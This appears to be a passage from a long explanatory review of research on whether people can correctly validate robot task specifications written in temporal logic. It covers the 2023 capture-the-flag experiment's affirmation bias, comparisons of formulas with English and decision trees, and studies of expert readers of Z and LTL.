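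Their remaining suggestion is satisficing, a term from the work of Herbert Simon that means accepting the first option that is good enough. A participant may look for one plan that meets the specification and wins, and stop on finding it. Specification B shows how this can go wrong:

```
B    G[0,10](distance > 1)  ∧  F[0,30](at goal)
```

The reader sees that the robot has to reach the goal by step 30 and pictures it going straight up the left side of the map and along the top, which takes eight steps. The reader then checks the safety clause, which holds because the robot is never closer than four squares to the opponent on this route. The robot wins on this route, so the reader answers "valid".

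This reasoning is correct except for its last step. The reader has shown that at least one plan succeeds, but the question was whether every plan does.

The route the reader imagined can even lead to a loss. Once the robot has touched the goal at step 8, it has satisfied the right half of B for good, and nothing in B requires it to stay there. If it then heads straight down the right-hand side, it is two squares from the opponent at step 10, which the safety clause allows. At step 11 it is next to the opponent, but the clause no longer applies. The robot has obeyed B throughout and still lost the game three steps after reaching the goal. A reader who pictured it staying at the goal added that detail from common sense.

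The fault is easy to find for a reader who looks for it. The safety clause ends at step 10 and the run ends at step 30, so for 20 steps B doesn't restrict the robot's distance from the opponent. Comparing those two numbers takes a few seconds, but a reader who has already found a winning plan and considers the question settled has no reason to do it.

Satisficing and a general reluctance to say no predict different answers on specification C. Someone who satisfices, looking for only one winning plan, will find none under C because the goal is too far away, and will correctly answer "no plan". Someone who is reluctant to reject specifications should make mistakes on both B and C. Siu and colleagues interpret the particularly high error rate on specifications that allowed a loss as a possible sign of satisficing.

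Satisficing can't fully explain the errors, though. A person who always stopped at the first winning plan, but otherwise read the formulas perfectly, would be right about every valid specification and every impossible one, and would score above 50%. Participants averaged 45%, so they must also have made other mistakes, perhaps misreading a time window or overlooking a clause.

The programming experiment provides some indirect evidence of how people searched, which their answers alone cannot show. Kaufman and colleagues found that programmers spent an average of 123 seconds when they caught an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds when they wrongly accepted one. They then had ten more programmers think aloud. In 18 of the 29 cases where these programmers judged an assertion incorrect, they worked through an example on which it failed. In 14 of those 18, they already suspected a fault and used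 the example to confirm it. They only occasionally looked for a failing example when an assertion seemed right.

These observations suggest that the bias may come from difficulty finding faults rather than a preference for approval. Readers who answer "valid" whenever they look for a fault and don't find one will approve too often if they are bad at finding faults. A warning or a penalty might correct a preference for approval, but readers who don't know how to search for a losing run would need help with the search.

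### Objections to the experiment

Capture the flag on a grid is an artificial task, and Siu and colleagues do not use it to predict how well people would judge real robots. They defend the experiment by pointing out that their specifications were simple compared with the rules nearly any mobile robot would need. If people cannot judge short specifications for a simple game, longer ones for a complicated building should be harder to judge.

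That reply is convincing about length but less so about familiarity. A nurse who works alongside a delivery robot knows which corridors are busy and might notice that a rule about them is missing. Nobody had that kind of knowledge of the game. But familiarity can also mislead. Siu and colleagues cite experiments by Vinter and colleagues in which computer scientists trained in the specification language Z fell back on informal reasoning when a formal statement referred to real-world things. People make the same type of mistake when they assume a robot will stay at its destination because a sensible person would.

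The participants were also new to the task, even the experts, because Siu and colleagues had invented the scenarios for the experiment. In the studies of Z, years of experience predicted accuracy better than type of training, so long practice might help here as well. Siu and colleagues accept this, but doubt that there will ever be a sizeable group of robot users with experience of formal specifications. If formulas are inherently interpretable, a short introduction with practice questions should have been enough. But the experiment provides little evidence about whether a professional inspector could learn to do this over several years.

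Participants earned $0.67 for each correct answer, whether they approved a valid specification or caught a faulty one, and there was no extra penalty for approving a faulty one. Answering "valid" every time would have earned about $10 in bonuses, while the average participant earned about $9. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes in real validation can lead to job losses or cause legal and safety problems. They suggest that researchers try framing the task in terms of losses, because people react more strongly to losses than to gains.

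Higher stakes would probably reduce the number of approvals. Suppose a reader thinks that a specification is valid with probability p, and that wrongly approving is c times as bad as wrongly rejecting. The reader should then approve only if

```
p  >  c / (1 + c)
```

The confidence a reader needs before approving a specification is 50% when the two errors are equally bad, and 95% when wrongly approving is 19 times as bad as wrongly rejecting. But a reader who only raises this threshold will reject more good specifications as well as more faulty ones. Penalties would improve people's ability to tell them apart only if they also made people search harder for faults, and this experiment could not show whether they would.

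Participants also did not know what proportion of the specifications was valid. Someone who assumed that most were valid would have had good reason to lean towards "valid", and the apparent bias would partly reflect a wrong guess about the proportion. People who work with a real system usually have some idea of how often its specifications are right. Siu and colleagues think they would probably rely more on remembered examples than on the actual rate, and leave open how this would interact with the affirmation bias.

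For the same reason, the 45% figure doesn't necessarily apply outside this experiment. If 95% of the specifications in a workplace were valid, an inspector who approved all of them unread would be 95% accurate but would miss every fault. The important measure there is how often people catch faulty specifications, and people in this experiment were poor at catching them.

The experiment did not include a group that judged the robot by other means, such as watching a sample of its runs, so it cannot show that people would be better off without a specification. A formula could be the best available description of a robot's task even if most readers cannot tell from it whether the robot will always succeed.

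### Replications and related experiments since 2023

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication in 2025 or 2026. The closest study is still the experiment by Hurley and colleagues, from the same laboratory, which used a different game and different answer choices. The evidence for an affirmation bias among lay readers of STL comes from a single experiment.

Later work has examined easier or different tasks. In *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025), participants gave demonstrations and specifications for packing a box. The researchers tested how well their software captured what participants intended, but did not ask them to judge whether a finished specification was valid.

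*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. People with no training in logic used a tool called ASQ-IT to describe the behaviour of a software agent among other cars, through queries in a version of LTL for finite runs. They did very well at both interpreting and writing queries. When they made mistakes, they often confused "behind" with "in front of", or ignored a constraint on the agent's run. This is good evidence that lay users can learn to read short temporal statements. It is consistent with the 2023 result, because a query describes a particular kind of behaviour, and the reader does not have to imagine everything else the agent might do.

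### What the researchers recommend

Siu and colleagues "strongly recommend" that the formal methods community stop, for now, broadly claiming that formal specifications are inherently interpretable or that this interpretability is an advantage in practical use. In their view, such claims mean almost nothing unless researchers specify who can interpret the specification and for what purpose, and then supply evidence. They add that even the narrower assumption that trained people can use formal semantics to validate a system lacks good support.

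In an interview with MIT News, Siu said he wanted researchers to examine claims of interpretability as closely as claims of accuracy. When researchers say that a machine learning system is accurate, he noted, their colleagues ask how accurate it is and on what data, and reject the claim if they get no answer.

One experiment is enough to justify this recommendation because the recommendation is about who must provide evidence. Researchers who call a formula interpretable without testing it on anyone are asking readers to assume that people will understand it, and the 2023 result makes that assumption hard to defend when the purpose is validation. The experiment does not show that people can never use formal specifications. Siu told MIT News that he and his colleagues did not think "we should abandon formal specifications" as a way to explain a system's behaviour. He wanted much more work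 on how to present them and on the procedures people follow when using them.

One change that Siu and colleagues propose is aimed at the affirmation bias. An engineer could show people several specifications and ask which one is valid, instead of asking whether a particular one is. A reader who saw A and B side by side could not approve both, and would have a reason to ask why one safety clause ends at step 30 and the other at step 10. Siu and colleagues did not test this, and the engineer would first need to be confident that at least one of the specifications was valid.

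## Are English or decision trees easier to use than formulas?

In a 2023 experiment, Siu and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between people shown temporal logic formulas, English translations, or decision trees. They had expected both the English and the decision trees to improve accuracy, and participants did prefer the English. Researchers working with other notations have found clear effects of format, but they asked their participants easier questions than whether a robot will always win.

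### How the formats differed

The English text was a literal, line-by-line rendering that kept the logical structure of the formula. The illustrative round trip from capture the flag, F[0,15](at flag ∧ F[0,15](at home)), would come out roughly like this:

```
At some step from 0 to 15, all of the following are true:
    the robot is at the flag
    At some step from 0 to 15 steps later:
        the robot is at home
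```

A reader of the English no longer needs to know what F and ∧ mean. But they still have to add the two windows together to find that the robot may get home as late as step 30, because that number appears in neither the formula nor the English.

The researchers tried decision trees partly because writers on machine learning have called them "intrinsically interpretable". A tree is most useful when a formula contains alternatives. The formula learned by Aasi and colleagues' software, (φ1 ∧ φ2) ∨ (¬φ1 ∧ φ3), mentions φ1 twice, but a tree needs it only once:

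```
G[470,491](z < 1.69) ?
├── yes:  G[473,490](v_y ≥ 3.31) ?
│         ├── yes:  allowed
│         └── no:   not allowed
└── no:   F[473,491](y < 10.54) ?
          ├── yes:  allowed
          └── no:   not allowed
```

A decision tree makes it clearer how the conditions combine, but the reader still has to understand the temporal statement at each node before taking either branch. For a specification like B from the worked example, which only requires that two clauses both hold, the tree is two questions in a row and adds very little.

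### Accuracy and preference

The regression that found a strong effect of validity found no significant effect of format (p > 0.05). Siu and colleagues do not report the average score for each format, so readers cannot tell which scored highest or by how much.

After the test, participants rated each format on five-point scales for confidence, understanding and ease of validation. They tended to rate text highest, but the differences were small. On confidence, text and trees differed by about a fifth of a standard deviation (d = 0.216, p = 0.019), which was not significant under the stricter threshold the researchers used to account for multiple comparisons.

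Participants' written comments were more emphatic. Several stressed how much it helped to see the meaning of the symbols spelled out, and said that the text was closer to natural language. Some found the trees the hardest format, while others found them the easiest, or at least easier than raw formulas. If trees help some readers and hinder others, these effects could cancel out in an average. Siu and colleagues do not report whether people scored better with the format they liked, which would help to settle this.

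The ratings are good evidence that people prefer text, but this preference did not come with a detectable gain in accuracy. The ratings are therefore a poor basis for a company to choose a format for validation.

### What the null result can rule out

"No significant difference" means that the experiment did not detect a difference, and small experiments miss small differences. The 62 participants gave 1,860 answers between them, or about 620 per format if the formats were equally common. Taking 45% as the typical accuracy, the uncertainty in a comparison between two formats is:

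```
standard error  =  √(2 × 0.45 × 0.55 / 620)  ≈  0.028
95% margin      =  1.96 × 0.028              ≈  5.5 percentage points
```

With a margin of this size, a true advantage of five points would reach significance in only about 40% of experiments, and one of ten points in more than 90%. The null result is therefore fairly good evidence against a large benefit from English or trees, but weak evidence against a small one.

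That calculation is probably optimistic, because it treats every answer as independent and ignores differences between specifications. Siu and colleagues do not report how they divided the 60 cases among the formats. If each specification appeared in all three formats, each format would have the same mix of easy and hard ones. If each appeared in only one, every format would have about 20 specifications, and one format could get more than its share of hard ones by chance. In that case, a standard deviation of 20 points in accuracy between specifications would alone produce a margin of about 12 points. That much variation is plausible, given how widely Kaufman and colleagues' results varied from one Python function to the next.

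A benefit too small for the experiment to detect might not matter much. If text were 5.5 points better than each of the other formats and the overall average were still 45%, accuracy with text would be about 49%, which is about what someone would score by approving every specification without reading it.

Participants had also learned STL notation before the test, so the experiment compared English with formulas they had been taught to read. A ward manager without that training could do almost nothing with a raw formula, so English would probably help them far more than it helped the participants.

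### Longer and more deeply nested specifications

Siu and colleagues measured a specification's complexity by its number of symbols, counting repeats, and by the depth of its abstract syntax tree, a diagram that places each operator above the parts it applies to. More nesting makes the tree deeper. Their specifications had 17 to 49 symbols and tree depths of 2 to 4.

Neither measure had a significant effect on accuracy. Mistakes tended to increase slightly with both, and the researchers think stronger influences may have masked a real effect.

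The range was too narrow to show that complexity is harmless. Siu and colleagues quote part of an LTL specification for a robot that plays a search game. One clause applies the same nine-symbol condition to each of 35 regions. Written out in full, with the conditions joined by "and", the clause would have 349 symbols, about seven times as many as the longest specification in the experiment. But symbol counts can overstate how hard a specification is to understand. Logicians shorten this clause to a single line, with an instruction to repeat the condition for i from 1 to 35, and a reader who understands the condition once understands all 35 copies.

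Participants' accuracy also had little room to fall. It was already close to that of someone who approves most specifications without reading them, and that person would do equally well whether a specification had 17 symbols or 49. Complexity could reduce accuracy much more among readers who do well on short specifications.

Neither the number of symbols in a specification nor its depth captures what makes a fault hard to find. Specifications A and B are equal on both measures, but only A is valid.

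Research on classification models, which sort cases into categories, has found similar problems with measures of size. *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2014) reviews this research and cites evidence that a model with a few long rules is harder to understand than an equally large model with more but shorter rules. Rules also get harder to understand as they include more variables and constants, and every time window in STL adds two constants.

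### Are the symbols the problem?

Siu and colleagues argue that unfamiliar or forgotten symbols alone cannot explain people's difficulty, because the text format had no symbols and some participants already knew formal methods. This inference is reasonable, because if symbols had been the main obstacle, removing them should have produced a large improvement, which is the kind of effect the experiment was best able to detect.

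The earlier study by Greenman and colleagues supports this. Participants tended to do well when translating formulas into English but made many more mistakes when translating English into formulas. Turning symbols into words seems to be one of the easier steps, at least for people with training.

Reasoning about every trajectory may not be the only remaining difficulty. The text format changed the vocabulary but kept the nesting and the time windows, so readers still had to work out how the parts fit together before they could look for a losing trajectory. An experiment that changes only the words cannot show which of these two steps people failed at.

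English may also introduce mistakes. One informal habit that Vinter and colleagues observed in computer scientists was matching bias, which is treating a case as relevant because its wording matches a rule's, even if the rule does not apply. Someone who reads B in English sees the phrase "the distance to the opponent is greater than 1", recognises the rule of the game, and may feel reassured, even though the phrase applies to only 11 of the 31 steps. Such mistakes could cancel out any benefit from plain words and leave no overall difference.

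A better test of symbols against reasoning would include a version in English that isn't literal. For specification B, it could be:

```
Up to and including step 10, the robot must stay more than one
    square away from the opponent.
After step 10 it may go anywhere, even onto the opponent's square.
It must be at the goal at least once by step 30, but need not stay.
```

This version describes the same set of trajectories as B, but its second sentence reveals the fault because the writer has already worked out one of the formula's consequences. If people judged this version accurately and the literal English poorly, their main difficulty would be working out the consequences. Siu and colleagues did not test this kind of text, and software that translates one operator at a time would not produce it.

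### Grouping a formula into named parts

In *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications*, Luo and Liu (2024) report a user study in which the form of a specification made a clear difference. They use a version of LTL for runs of finite length and propose splitting a long "flat" formula into short ones, with a formula at the top that refers to the others by name.

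One of their tasks was for a robot arm to place a circular block first, then a diamond and a star in either order, and a heart last. In the formulas below, s means that the robot is at the place where a block starts, and t that it is at the place where the block belongs:

```
Flat
    F(s_circle ∧ F t_circle)  ∧  F(s_diamond ∧ F t_diamond)
    ∧  F(s_star ∧ F t_star)   ∧  F(s_heart ∧ F t_heart)
    ∧  (¬s_diamond U t_circle)  ∧  (¬s_star U t_circle)
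    ∧  (¬s_heart U t_diamond)   ∧  (¬s_heart U t_star)

Hierarchical
    φ   =  F(φ1 ∧ F(φ2 ∧ F φ3))
    φ1  =  F(s_circle ∧ F t_circle)
    φ2  =  F(s_diamond ∧ F t_diamond)  ∧  F(s_star ∧ F t_star)
    φ3  =  F(s_heart ∧ F t_heart)
```

The top line of the hierarchical version gives the full order of the blocks, while a reader of the flat version has to reconstruct it from four separate "until" clauses.

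Luo and Liu recruited 25 people online, all at undergraduate level or above and with a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. After a short introduction to LTL, participants saw formulas for four tasks, each in both forms, and chose which of four English instructions matched. The researchers excluded people with low accuracy, which left 20.

| | Flat | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|
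| Correct answers | 52 of 80 (65.0%) | 69 of 80 (86.3%) |
| Average time per question | 78.3 seconds | 47.1 seconds |

The difference of 21 points is unlikely to be due to chance, since its margin of error would be about 13 points either way if the answers were independent. Participants also compared the two forms side by side on seven tasks, and judged the hierarchical one easier and clearer in 72.9% of 140 comparisons. They had no such clear preference on a task with only two constraints on the order of the blocks, where the flat formula was simple enough.

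This is good evidence that grouping can help people grasp the gist of a formula. It is less relevant to lay users, because the participants had technical backgrounds and the researchers had removed those who did badly. The hierarchical formulas can also be shorter, which may explain part of the benefit. In the example above, they have 29 operators and propositions, compared with 43 in the flat version.

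The two versions of each task were also not equivalent, as Luo and Liu acknowledge. The flat formula above forbids the robot to pick up the diamond until the circle is in place. The hierarchical logic lets a robot that can carry several blocks pick up the diamond early, as long as it does not finish the diamond's part of the task before the circle's. A participant could match both formulas to the right instruction without noticing this difference. But the early pick-up could be decisive for validation, for instance if two blocks were too heavy for the arm.

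### Replacing formulas with standard phrases

In the 1990s, Matthew Dwyer and colleagues collected the requirements that engineers write most often and gave each a standard phrase. These property specification patterns hide the formulas behind them. The last row of the table uses a "scope", which limits a pattern to part of a run. W means "weak until", which, unlike U, doesn't require its right-hand side to ever happen.

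| Pattern | Equivalent in LTL |
|---|---|
| a never occurs | G ¬a |
| a leads-to b | G (a ⇒ F b) |
| a precedes b | ¬b W a |
| between p and q [a never occurs] | G ((p ∧ ¬q ∧ F q) ⇒ (¬a U q)) |

Czepa and Zdun (2020), in *On the Understandability of Temporal Properties Formalized in Linear Temporal Logic*, ran two controlled experiments with 216 participants in total to test how well people understood requirements in this form. Each person received requirements in one of three languages: LTL, the patterns, or Event Processing Language (EPL), which programmers use to monitor streams of events. A requirement in EPL begins with a provisional verdict, such as "satisfied so far", and lists the events that would change it.

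People understood the patterns best, then EPL, then LTL. The differences were statistically significant and appeared in both experiments. Each person worked with only one language, unlike in the robot experiment, so nobody could carry over what they learned from one language to another.

Whereas that study was about understanding existing requirements, *Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic, event processing language* (Czepa, Amiri and colleagues, 2019) looked at writing them. The researchers asked 215 computer science students (149 bachelor's and 66 master's) to formalise the kind of rules businesses have to comply with. Students who used the patterns made the fewest mistakes overall, though the more advanced students seemed to do equally well with event processing language.

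An example in their article suggests that symbols do cause mistakes, even among specialists. They take the rule that activity 2 must not happen unless activity 1 has already happened, and give this as a correct translation:

```
¬activity2 U activity1
```

But if neither activity takes place, the formula is false because activity 1 never happens, even though nobody has broken the rule. "Activity 1 precedes activity 2" avoids this problem because, in that pattern, activity 1 is only a precondition for activity 2. A well-chosen phrase can therefore remove a source of error that would remain if each operator were translated literally.

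Rules written in standard phrases can still have loopholes. Suppose a hospital robot has the rule "between leaving the dock and reaching the ward [using the public lift never occurs]". The rule applies only if the robot eventually reaches the ward, so a robot that never gets there can use the public lift without breaking it. A reader would have to think of that case to see the fault. Czepa and Zdun's results make it likely that people would understand what such a rule is about, but the study did not test whether they would find its loopholes. The patterns in the table also lack time windows like those in STL.

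### Tables, trees and decision diagrams

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared four ways of presenting models that sort cases into categories, as a bank might sort loan applicants. Participants used binary decision trees, ordinary if-then rules, "oblique" rules that test weighted combinations of several quantities at once, and decision tables, which set out combinations of conditions in a grid with an outcome for each. They were significantly more accurate, faster and more confident with tables than with trees or either kind of rule, and they voted tables the easiest to use.

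Piltaver and colleagues tested students with little experience of such models. Larger models made the students slower, less accurate and less confident, an effect of complexity that the robot experiment did not detect. The students also found it considerably harder to answer questions about a model's logic, such as whether it supports a general statement, than to classify a single case. This resembles the gap between checking one trajectory and judging all of them.

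A tree suits the easier of these jobs. Given a run of the robot, the reader answers the question at each node and arrives at "allowed" or "not allowed". But to validate a specification, the reader has to work backwards from every "allowed" at the bottom of the tree and ask whether any losing run could end up there. The layout of a tree doesn't help with that search. The models that Huysmans and colleagues used also did not involve time, so the advantage they found for tables may not carry over to temporal logic.

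People sometimes use "decision diagram" as another name for a decision tree, but they are different formats, and Siu and colleagues used trees. Mues, Huysmans and colleagues (2004), in *Comprehensible Credit-Scoring Knowledge Visualization Using Decision Tables and Diagrams*, describe decision diagrams as a generalisation of trees that mainly hardware designers have studied. In a tree, branches never come together again. In a diagram, several branches can lead to the same node. Suppose that a robot must visit one of two docks and one of two wards. As a decision diagram, the specification has four questions:

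```
1   F dock1 ?    yes: go to 3    no: go to 2
2   F dock2 ?    yes: go to 3    no: not allowed
3   F ward1 ?    yes: allowed    no: go to 4
4   F ward2 ?    yes: allowed    no: not allowed
```

A tree has to repeat questions 3 and 4 under both docks, which makes six questions in total. With five such either-or requirements, a tree that asks the questions in this order needs 62 questions and the diagram needs ten. Piltaver and colleagues mention repeated subtrees as a known disadvantage of trees, so diagrams might be easier to read, but they might also be harder because the reader has to follow several routes into the same question.

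Mues and colleagues compared how compactly decision diagrams and tables could represent rules from two sets of credit data, but this comparison did not measure how well people understood them. No one appears to have tested decision diagrams of temporal specifications on people, so the 2023 null result applies only to decision trees.

Siu and colleagues recommend looking for equivalent forms of a specification that are easier for people to use. The results for decision tables suggest one that might suit short STL formulas, namely a table with a row for each stretch of time. Specification B would look like this:

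| Steps | Distance to opponent | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | greater than 1 | at the goal at least once by step 30 |
| 11 to 30 | no limit | (same requirement) |

Software could fill in such a table by comparing the windows in the formula. The table would show the words "no limit", whereas readers of the formula, the literal English or the tree have to notice that no limit is given. No one has tested this layout, and it would work only for clauses whose windows begin and end at fixed steps. In a nested formula such as G[0,10] F[0,5] (at charger), the inner window shifts with each step of the outer one, so the table would have no fixed rows.

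## Do people trained in formal methods judge specifications better?

In the 2023 experiment, people who knew formal methods judged specifications slightly better than people who did not, and they were highly confident even when wrong. Other studies of trained readers have found much higher accuracy, but their questions were each about a single rule or run.

### Familiarity with formal methods and accuracy

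Siu and colleagues counted 13 participants as familiar with formal methods and 49 as unfamiliar. They corrected self-ratings only by lowering them, to be sure that everyone they counted as an expert was one. A modest expert who rated themselves a three would therefore have stayed among the 49, making the two groups look more alike than they were. Familiarity also predicted correct answers with the original ratings, so the result doesn't depend on the corrections.

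The rank correlation between familiarity and score was 0.279 (p = 0.019). It compares the order of participants by familiarity with their order by score, and would be 1 if the two orders were identical and around 0 if they were unrelated. Familiarity accounts for about 8% of the variation in score rank (0.279 squared is 0.08). With 62 participants, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.03 to 0.5.

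Siu and colleagues do not give each group's average score, but the correlation allows a rough estimate. If it came entirely from a difference between the two groups, participants familiar with formal methods would average about 17 out of 30 and the others about 13. Only 13 participants were familiar with them, so that group's average has a margin of error of nearly four questions either way. The true average for people like them could be anywhere from about 13, no better than the others, to 21. That range includes 15, roughly what someone would score by approving every specification without reading it.

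The correlation also does not show that training caused the higher scores, since people who are good at this kind of puzzle may be more likely to study formal methods. The researchers' regression accounted for age and education but not for aptitude. Education was significant in the regression (p = 0.014), but its rank correlation with score was not (p = 0.079). The researchers did not analyze education further, because people with the same degree level could have had very different training.

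The researchers also compared how often each group gave each of the three answers, whether right or wrong, and found no significant differences. The difference closest to significance was for "no plan" (p = 0.025, against a threshold of 0.017 corrected for multiple comparisons). The familiar group could still score higher, because two people can approve the same number of specifications while one of them chooses better. But with 13 experts, the comparison is weak evidence that experts approve specifications as readily as everyone else.

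### Confidence and calibration

People are well calibrated if their confidence matches how often they are right. When they say they are 90% sure, they should be right about nine times in ten. Suppose three inspectors each judge 20 specifications and state how sure they are:

| | Answers given as "90% sure" | Answers given as "60% sure" | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 9 of 10 right | 6 of 10 right | 15 of 20 |
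| Ben | 6 of 10 right | 3 of 10 right | 9 of 20 |
| Cara | 9 of 20 right | none | 9 of 20 |

Ann is well calibrated. Ben and Cara are both overconfident and equally accurate, but Ben's confidence is still useful. A colleague with time to recheck ten of Ben's answers would choose the ones Ben was less sure of and find seven of his eleven mistakes. Cara's confidence doesn't indicate which of her answers are more likely to be wrong, so rechecking any ten would find five or six mistakes on average.

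The experiment's five-point confidence scale doesn't translate into percentages, so we can't calculate exactly how well calibrated the participants were, but we can check whether they were more confident when they were right. The 49 unfamiliar participants were very slightly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong (p = 0.002, d = 0.123). With a difference of that size, one participant's average confidence when right would exceed another's average when wrong only about 53% of the time.

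The 13 participants familiar with formal methods were very confident whether they were right or wrong, with no significant difference. This sample is too small to show whether experts are worse than lay users at sensing their own errors. If the experts had shown the same small rise in confidence when right as the others did, a test with 13 people would have detected it only about a third of the time.

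Their high confidence is harder to explain away. Even at 21 correct answers out of 30, the top of the plausible range, they would have been wrong on nearly a third of the specifications. An organisation might let inspectors approve a specification only when they are very sure, but that rule would offer little protection if they are just as sure when they are wrong.

Siu and colleagues also suggest that the formal methods community, like these participants, is overconfident about how interpretable specifications are. Thirteen people are weak evidence about a whole field, but Siu and colleagues' audit of 25 papers supports the claim better.

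### Trained readers of Z

Much earlier studies tested people trained in formal methods, mostly using the specification language Z. A Z specification typically describes what a single operation does to a program's state, so these studies did not require people to reason about long sequences of events.

Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot, in *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*, report on four experiments with 120 staff, students and software professionals. All of them knew some Z, and they had used it for 4.6 years on average. One experiment tested "if-then" rules, including this one from a program that monitors a nuclear reactor:

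```
coolertemp > Maxtemp  ⇒  ¬(reactor_status = Ok)
```

Participants learned that the status was not "Ok" after the operation, and had to say what followed about the cooler's temperature. Nothing followed, not even that the temperature was above the maximum, because under the rule something other than heat could also have changed the status. In everyday conversation people often take "if" to mean "if and only if", and these trained readers sometimes read the formal symbol the same way. On some versions of this type of question, up to 45% of them drew an invalid conclusion.

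Overall they did well. They were right 98% of the time when they only had to apply a rule forwards, and 73% when they had to recognise that nothing follows from a rule whose condition is false. Accuracy was 90% for rules about realistic systems such as the reactor and 79% for rules about colours and shapes. In the other experiments, however, the abstract version was often easier, so real-world content can either help or mislead trained readers.

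Accuracy in the "if-then" experiment also rose with experience. It had a correlation of 0.41 with years of using Z and 0.45 with self-rated expertise, both stronger than the 0.279 in the robot experiment. In *Evaluating formal specifications*, the doctoral thesis behind this work, Vinter (1998) also found that experience and expertise influenced how people reasoned. According to Siu and colleagues' summary of the thesis, experience mattered more than the type of training, and short courses helped people to read specifications but not to interpret them correctly. Experienced users may do better partly because people who find formal notation difficult are likely to stop using it.

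The wording of a rule can matter as much as the reader's expertise. Vinter and colleagues built a statistical model from their results and applied it to a missile guidance program that had reported a hit. The reader's task was to work out that the missile's current position was the target's. The two rules below are equivalent, because the program can report only a hit or a miss. The model gives these chances of a correct answer (the 79% is calculated from its published coefficients):

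| Wording of the rule | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| current ≠ target ⇒ report = Miss | 79% | 96% |
| report = Hit ⇒ current = target | 97% | 99.5% |

A model predicts that a novice given the easier wording will do about as well as an expert given the harder one. The model accounted for only 18% of the variation in answers, but its predictions agree with the view of Loomes and Vinter (1996), in *Formal methods*, that writers can reduce errors by choosing different but equivalent expressions.

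### A more optimistic study of students

*Formal Specification Comprehension* (Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer, 2014) was more favourable. It concluded that about two months of modest training is enough for people to understand specifications, and that the earlier findings about Z "do not necessarily hold". In the study, 25 students in the last third of their university course saw a small Z specification with some input data and chose the results it would produce. As noted earlier, the students' accuracy fell from 89% on symbols to 79% on implications and 63% on incomplete operations.

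The students averaged 79%, the same as the more experienced readers' accuracy on rules about colours and shapes. They got 83% of simple implications right and 66% of implications nested inside other implications. The disagreement is largely about whether around 80% counts as understanding.

The 63% figure is the most relevant to judging a robot's specification. An incomplete operation in Z leaves part of the outcome open. If the operation does not mention a variable, its new value can be anything the specification allows, whereas in most programming languages it would stay the same. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer think their students were tempted to read the specifications as programs. A reader may make the same mistake with Specification B, which places no limit on the robot's distance from the opponent after step 10, by assuming that whatever held before will continue.

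They advise writers to state what an operation does in every case, as the non-literal English version of B does for the steps after step 10.

### Checking one run at a time

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), who worked with LTL, provide the data closest to the robot experiment. Their project began after two of them heard a roboticist make a mistake while introducing LTL at a research talk. Nobody in the audience pointed it out, although some of them knew the logic.

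In one of their tasks, people saw a formula and a trace of five states, the last of which repeated for ever, and answered whether the trace satisfied the formula. Most of the traces showed a panel of red, green and blue lights. For example:

```
Formula:   Red U Blue
Trace:     {Red}  {Red}  {Red}  {Red}  {Red} (repeats for ever)
```

The answer is no, because the blue light never comes on. The researchers gave such questions to 57 students, to 29 researchers who had used LTL before, and to 11 students who reasoned aloud as they worked. They then counted the wrong answers that they could trace to a particular misunderstanding:

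| Group | Yes-or-no answers | Errors from an identified misunderstanding |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 513 | 64 (12%) |
| 29 researchers | 116 | 4 (3%) |
| 11 students thinking aloud | 99 | 14 (14%) |

The researchers made far fewer of these errors. They saw traces as pictures, but this clearer display can explain only part of their advantage, because the students who thought aloud also saw pictures and still made more mistakes than the first group, who read the traces as text. This is good evidence that experienced users of LTL are better at applying a formula to a run, but not that their experience made them better.

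The researchers did less well at translation. They made mistakes in 15% of their translations from LTL into English and 28% of those from English into LTL, compared with 23% and 47% for the larger group of students. Greenman and colleagues chose many of these questions because they had caused trouble in an earlier round, so these error rates are probably higher than in ordinary work.

In the reanalysis by Siu and colleagues, right answers significantly outnumbered wrong ones in every comparison except the one for students who thought aloud about mismatches (traces that do not satisfy the formula). The larger group of students also had more trouble with mismatches than with matches. The researchers liken this to their own participants' tendency to approve faulty specifications.

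One misunderstanding could explain much of this pattern, which makes the parallel weaker than it looks. By far the most common error was thinking that "Red until Blue" is true even if the blue light never comes on. It accounted for 29 of the 64 errors in the larger group of students and nine of the 14 among those who thought aloud. Reading "until" this way can make a mismatch look like a match, but never the reverse. People who misunderstood only this operator would therefore do worse on mismatches even if they had no general tendency to say yes.

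The higher scores in this study also cannot be compared directly with the 45% in the robot experiment, where people chose from three answers and had to consider every permitted run. Even the researchers, if they independently misjudged 3% to 4% of traces, would have about an even chance of making at least one mistake in 20 traces. They would also have to choose which 20 to check, a skill that trace questions do not test.

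### Would experts use a model checker instead?

The robot experiment may have tested formal methods experts on something they rarely do. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that experts usually work with specifications at a higher level, for example by using them to learn about a system's properties, and may have little practice validating them by hand. Experience in auditing or quality assurance, where people look for ways that rules can be broken, might prepare people better for this task than learning to write specifications, but none of these studies tested that idea.

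In practice, an expert who doubted specification B would probably use a model checker. The rules for winning the game are exactly those in specification A, so the expert could ask the software to search for a losing run that B allows:

```
find a run τ such that   τ satisfies B   and   τ does not satisfy A
```

The software would soon return a run like the one where the robot waits in its corner for ten steps and then walks into the opponent. An expert using it could score much higher than 17 out of 30, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well experts perform with their usual tools.

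But the search works only because someone has already written A. For a real robot, someone would first have to write what people want as a formula. The model checker would replace a reading task with a writing task, and the LTL researchers made the most mistakes when writing formulas. Greenman and colleagues warn that using a tool will not automatically expose a misunderstanding, because the system and the formula can be wrong in the same way, in which case the tool finds no counterexample.

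Software can find some faults without any information about what people want, such as when no run satisfies specification C or when two requirements contradict each other. *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023), a survey at the engineering company Bosch, asked about the time it takes to identify inconsistent formal specifications. Of roughly 40 participants, 44% considered the process slow, and three commented that a model checker shortens it. These are opinions, not measurements, but it makes sense to leave this job to a computer. Specification B would pass such a check because it is consistent and many runs satisfy it.

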